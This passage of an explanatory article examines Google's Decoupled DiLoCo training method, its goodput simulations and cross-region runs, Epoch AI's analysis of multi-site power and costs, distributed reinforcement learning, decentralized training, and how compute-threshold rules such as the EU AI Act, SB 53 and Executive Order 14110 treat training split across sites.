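The team tested quality by training models adapted from Google's open Gemma 4 family. The largest had 9 billion parameters and trained on 141 billion tokens. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on the text tests, against 67.8 for conventional data parallelism. On the image tests, it scored 55.3 against 56.2.

The gap on images was wider for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens, at 47.2 against 49.3. It disappeared when the team trained a model of that size on a trillion tokens, with scores of 58.8 and 58.7. Longer training seems to help Decoupled DiLoCo catch up. This is encouraging for frontier models, which train on very large amounts of text.

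After a light round of further training, the results were less even. Decoupled DiLoCo's model scored lower than the conventional one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). A second Decoupled DiLoCo model, trained with simulated hardware failures, scored 28.7 in mathematics. Differences this large suggest single scores from these small models are noisy. The team also cites a 2025 test by Acker and colleagues, in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism even before further training.

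The goodput figures come from a simulation. The team physically used on the order of a thousand chips, but it modeled clusters of up to 2.4 million, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would then have a failure about every 26 seconds:

$$\frac{31{,}536{,}000 \text{ seconds per year}}{1{,}200{,}000 \text{ chips}} \approx 26 \text{ seconds}$$

| Simulated setup | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips |
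|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that cannot drop failed chips | 72% | 27% |
| Data parallelism that can drop failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, compared 88% with 27%, the weaker of the two baselines. The fairer comparison is 88% against 58%, because Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 with a system that could drop failed chips and continue.

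The advantage also grows with the size of the cluster, from 10 percentage points at 150,000 simulated chips to 30 at 1.2 million. The team's rule of thumb is that a run with M learners has about the same goodput as a conventional run with 1/M as many chips. In the table, eight learners on 1.2 million chips match the goodput of a conventional run on 150,000.

To find out whether so many failures would harm the model, the team imposed the simulated failures on real training runs. When the simulation removed chips, the real run used a correspondingly smaller batch. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text both with and without the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. This tests the algorithm well, but it cannot reveal problems that appear only when engineers operate a million physical chips.

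### The 12-billion-parameter run across the United States

According to Douillard, Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2–5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. An appendix to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists eight learners: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest.

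The distributed run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. Synchronization took more time over the long-distance links but still finished within a single training step, so the chips did not wait for it.

The team found that conventional data-parallel training over the same slow links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. A rough calculation gives a similar result. At 2 bytes per value, the full gradients are 192 gigabits, which take 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps and 96 seconds at 2 Gbps. If a training step takes 5 seconds and none of the transfer overlaps with it, conventional training runs roughly 9 to 20 times slower. One of 24 equal fragments is 8 gigabits, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at the same speeds.

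The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" and notes that a large-scale effort would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. The run shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can train at nearly full speed over connections that would make synchronous training impractical. The "20 times faster" figure does not compare it with a well-connected synchronous system such as Google's own.

The announcement's bandwidth chart, which gives 198 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo, calls for similar caution. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips computing 95% of the time. The lower figure also assumes that learners round outer gradients to 4 bits. Without rounding, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps. In a separate test, rounding to 4 bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.09%, while rounding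 to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

Twelve billion parameters is also small for a 2026 model. Outside Google, Lidin and colleagues had pretrained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, over the internet on the machines of participants who did not have to trust one another. The Decoupled DiLoCo team counts the method used for Covenant-72B as a variant of DiLoCo.

### Idle chips and mixed generations

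Learners do not have to keep pace with one another, so they can join partway through a run or use different hardware. Google calls joining partway through "scavenging" and tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model. Four learners were always available, and others came and went to imitate a day-and-night cycle. The total computation stayed the same, and extra learners were available for half of it.

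When the extra learners doubled the available compute, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time. Conventional data parallelism took 102%, because moving the model to new machines and synchronizing with them used up all the time saved. The 75% is the best possible result, because half the work takes 50% of the original time at normal speed and the other half takes 25% at double speed. The average text score barely changed.

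To test mixed hardware, the team trained another 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, four on each of two TPU generations. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed. The experiment also shows how much the grace window matters.

| Syncer's rule | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
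| Wait for one learner, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Full asynchrony, with no grace window, kept every chip busy but made the model clearly worse, because the syncer usually merged changes from only one learner at a time. Decoupled DiLoCo restored the quality by adding a short wait, which brought enough learners into each merge.

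Douillard argues that mixing chip generations keeps older chips useful for longer. It would also help during upgrades, since new chips do not reach every data center at once.

### Does Google use DiLoCo for Gemini?

The Decoupled DiLoCo team expects that putting availability first will become "necessary", not merely an advantage, as training expands to distant clusters with limited bandwidth and unreliable hardware. Jeff Dean, one of the project's advisers and sponsors, had said in 2025 that scale might push Google toward more asynchrony. He was also the first author of the 2012 DistBelief paper.

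On 19 August 2026, Google updated MaxText, its open-source software for training language models, to support Streaming DiLoCo on TPU clusters joined by slow networks. This makes the method easier for other developers to use, but it is not evidence that Google trains Gemini with it.

In the April announcement, Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" pretraining. He also describes tightly synchronized training as highly effective for today's most advanced models, and writes that Google is "exploring diverse approaches" for future ones. The models he names in the DiLoCo tests are Gemma 4 models, which the team had modified to make training lighter. He names no Gemini model trained with DiLoCo, and Google had reported using synchronous data parallelism for Gemini 2.5.

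## What multi-site training changes about where compute can be placed

Synchronous training and DiLoCo both let a developer split a run across several sites, but DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth between them. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 10-second steps, synchronous training needs links of at least 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps), or 32 Tbps if each exchange has to finish in half a second. A version of DiLoCo that spreads each exchange evenly over 500 steps needs only 3.2 Gbps.

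A company with its own fiber can reach even 32 Tbps. According to Epoch AI, standard equipment can send 64 channels of 800 Gbps down a single pair of fibers, or about 51 Tbps. Getting a fiber route is harder. A developer can train synchronously between sites it has already connected, as Microsoft has connected Wisconsin and Atlanta, or between neighboring campuses like Google's, where a new route would be short. DiLoCo lets developers also use sites that have only ordinary connections, however far apart they are.

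In *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, Rich Miller (2026) expects Decoupled DiLoCo to supplement the giant training campuses rather than replace them, by using existing links to draw on spare capacity at other sites.

### One site or eight

Neither method reduces the number of chips or the total power. Suppose that a run requires 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and that the developer wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the developer needs

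$$\frac{10^{27}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6})} \approx 290{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The chips draw about 400 megawatts (MW) in total, at 1.4 kW for each chip and its share of the server. If they were split equally among eight learners, one per site, each site would have about 36,000 chips and draw about 50 MW.

The result depends on the hardware and the training method. Epoch AI's assumptions for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems imply about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second and 2.7 kW per chip, including cooling. DiLoCo could instead raise the power requirement, because it may need more compute. The second row of the table applies the 1.5-fold compute penalty that Epoch AI derived from small models, which is probably too high for a run this large.

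| Setup | Chips | Total power | Power at each of eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips, synchronous | 290,000 | 400 MW | 50 MW |
| H100-class chips, DiLoCo with 1.5 times the compute | 430,000 | 600 MW | 76 MW |
| GB200 chips, synchronous | 77,000 | 210 MW | 26 MW |

A utility can supply 50 MW in many more places than it can supply 400 MW, but each 50 MW site would still be a large industrial facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, 50 MW would cost more than $2 billion.

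### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network

Epoch AI's test of synchronous training over 4,800 km, which used a 72-trillion-parameter model, was part of a study of whether a developer could find 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity for one training run without building a 10 GW campus. Epoch AI looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle for much of the year, and chose 23 with about 300 to 800 megawatts each to spare. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, generates 2% of what it could in a year. The developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers in a ring of fiber.

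Each site in the ring exchanges data only with its two neighbors. The sites divide the gradients into 23 parts, and each part travels from site to site as each site adds its contribution. The finished sums then continue around the ring until every site has all of them. Each link carries about one model's worth of data in each direction, and adding more sites barely changes that amount.

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate |
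|---|---|
| Fiber route, 4,800 km at about $60,000 per km | $290 million |
| Network switches, about 240 per site | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Server racks, about 51,000 at $3 million each | $150 billion |

The network would therefore add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and servers.

The electricity supply is less certain. The spare capacity of the 23 plants totals 10.03 GW, so losing one would leave the run short, and Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much. Many of them also run mainly when demand peaks, which is when the data centers would have to cut back. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

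Epoch AI gives several reasons to prefer many medium-sized sites. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances.

Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, getting as much power as they could at each one and spreading out only when they had no alternative. A network of sites has more links that can fail and requires permits in several states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need much more communication. For clusters above 10 GW, Epoch AI expected networks of sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

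### What developers were building in 2026

Construction in 2026 supports the first part of that forecast, though it was a little slower than Epoch AI expected. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers of at least 1 GW to come online during the year. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed only one with more than 1 GW of operating IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. This was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824 MW. Those two may also have reached 1 GW if the forecast included cooling and other overheads.

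Planned campuses are larger. SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for a proposed campus in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus, according to the title of Maria Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). If OpenAI fills that campus, one site will have about as much power as Epoch AI spread over 23. But the campus is not yet operating, and New Carlisle, the largest data center in operation, had about a tenth of that capacity.

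Developers don't have to choose between giant sites and networks. Microsoft is building very large sites and connecting them too.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Epoch AI's 10 GW study assumed pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, because pretraining is the hardest case to run across distant sites. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimizer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

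Only the machines that update the weights need to exchange gradients. The machines that generate attempts can be anywhere, as long as they receive new weights from time to time and send back their text and scores. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up a few tens of kilobytes. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per value, but a 10 Gbps link can deliver them in under a minute. The generating machines can keep working in the meantime, because developers often let them use weights two to five updates old.

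The part of reinforcement learning that can move is generating text, which takes more chip time than computing the gradient. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, write that reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes, in which the model produces output, for every backward pass, which computes the gradient. That ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because a model needs a separate forward pass for each token it generates, while one backward pass can cover the whole attempt. Epoch AI points out that the backward pass still takes about twice as many operations as the matching forward computation. Generation takes more chip time because the chips spend much of it reading weights from memory, and chip time determines how much hardware a developer has to find room for.

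Prime Intellect tried this arrangement with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as training. If power were split the same way in the 400 MW example, the central site would need about 80 MW and the other 320 MW could be elsewhere.

That ratio comes from one small project and resulted partly from a filter that discarded attempts the model could learn nothing from. Kryś and colleagues also note that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though nobody has established whether decentralized training is the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

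### Would more organizations be able to train frontier models?

If distance matters less, the owners of the largest data centers might lose some of their advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this case in issue 418 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He calls distributed training a "political technology" because improving it makes it more likely that federations of organizations will train frontier models by sharing their computers over poor connections.

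Clark was responding to DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo from researchers at China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs. They partially trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 GPUs, using software to limit the connections to 1 Gbps. Training ran 357 times as fast as conventional data parallelism over the same connections. The model's loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for the conventional method. The researchers called the drop in quality negligible, but the loss was almost 8% higher, a much wider gap than Google's researchers found with DiLoCo in their scaling-law study. Clark cautions that the team didn't disclose how much text it used, and he suspects that centralized training will always be better because it spends less time communicating.

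His argument applies to only one kind of multi-site training. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" only for runs in which one organization coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes computers without a central coordinator. Google's multi-site Gemini runs are distributed. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed runs to strengthen the leading companies by helping them get around limits on electric power. Those companies can also quickly adopt any useful method that a decentralized project invents.

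Decentralized projects still train with far less compute than frontier labs. In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. But the compute used in decentralized training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

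Epoch AI doubts that the gap will close this decade. The projects need enough chips as well as bandwidth, and bandwidth is not Epoch AI's main worry because developers can still combine several ways of reducing communication. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have needed 100 days at its peak speed to complete 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fiftieth of the run in the eight-site example. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Because these two precedents differ so much, the forecast depends mostly on whether a project can pay its contributors.

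### Which rules depend on location

Governments have used two kinds of compute threshold, one for the number of operations used to train a model and one for the computing capacity in one place.

| Rule | Threshold | Does location matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, rule for models (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model | No |
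| US Executive Order 14110, rule for clusters (revoked) | Capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data center | Yes |

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes the threshold, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The model then counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties apply to all companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they train it.

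California's definition of a frontier model, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under either law, the run in the example counts as 10<sup>27</sup> operations whether the developer uses one site or eight.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a similar rule for models and a separate one requiring owners of computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. It defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected at more than 100 Gbps and theoretically capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). If a chip's theoretical peak is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the threshold is 100,000 chips. The example's 290,000 chips would be reportable as a cluster at one site, but not if they were split across eight sites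 with about 36,000 each. The order's rule for models would still have covered the run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

The cluster rule would have given the government a register of where large concentrations of chips were, even before anyone trained a model on them. A threshold for models cannot provide that information, and outsiders usually have to rely on a developer to tell them how much compute it has used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs.

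For runs by large companies, that warning seems too strong. A site with fifty megawatts of chips is still conspicuous, and Epoch AI considers compute easy to track when it sits in large data centers joined by dedicated fiber. It would be harder for an observer to tell which sites were working on the same model. The warning is more plausible for internet-based projects, whose machines could be small and widely scattered, but the largest of these runs in Epoch AI's study were well below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Kryś and colleagues also expect chip export controls to remain relevant, because training over slow links doesn't reduce the compute a model needs.

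SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other factors, whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers a particular model.
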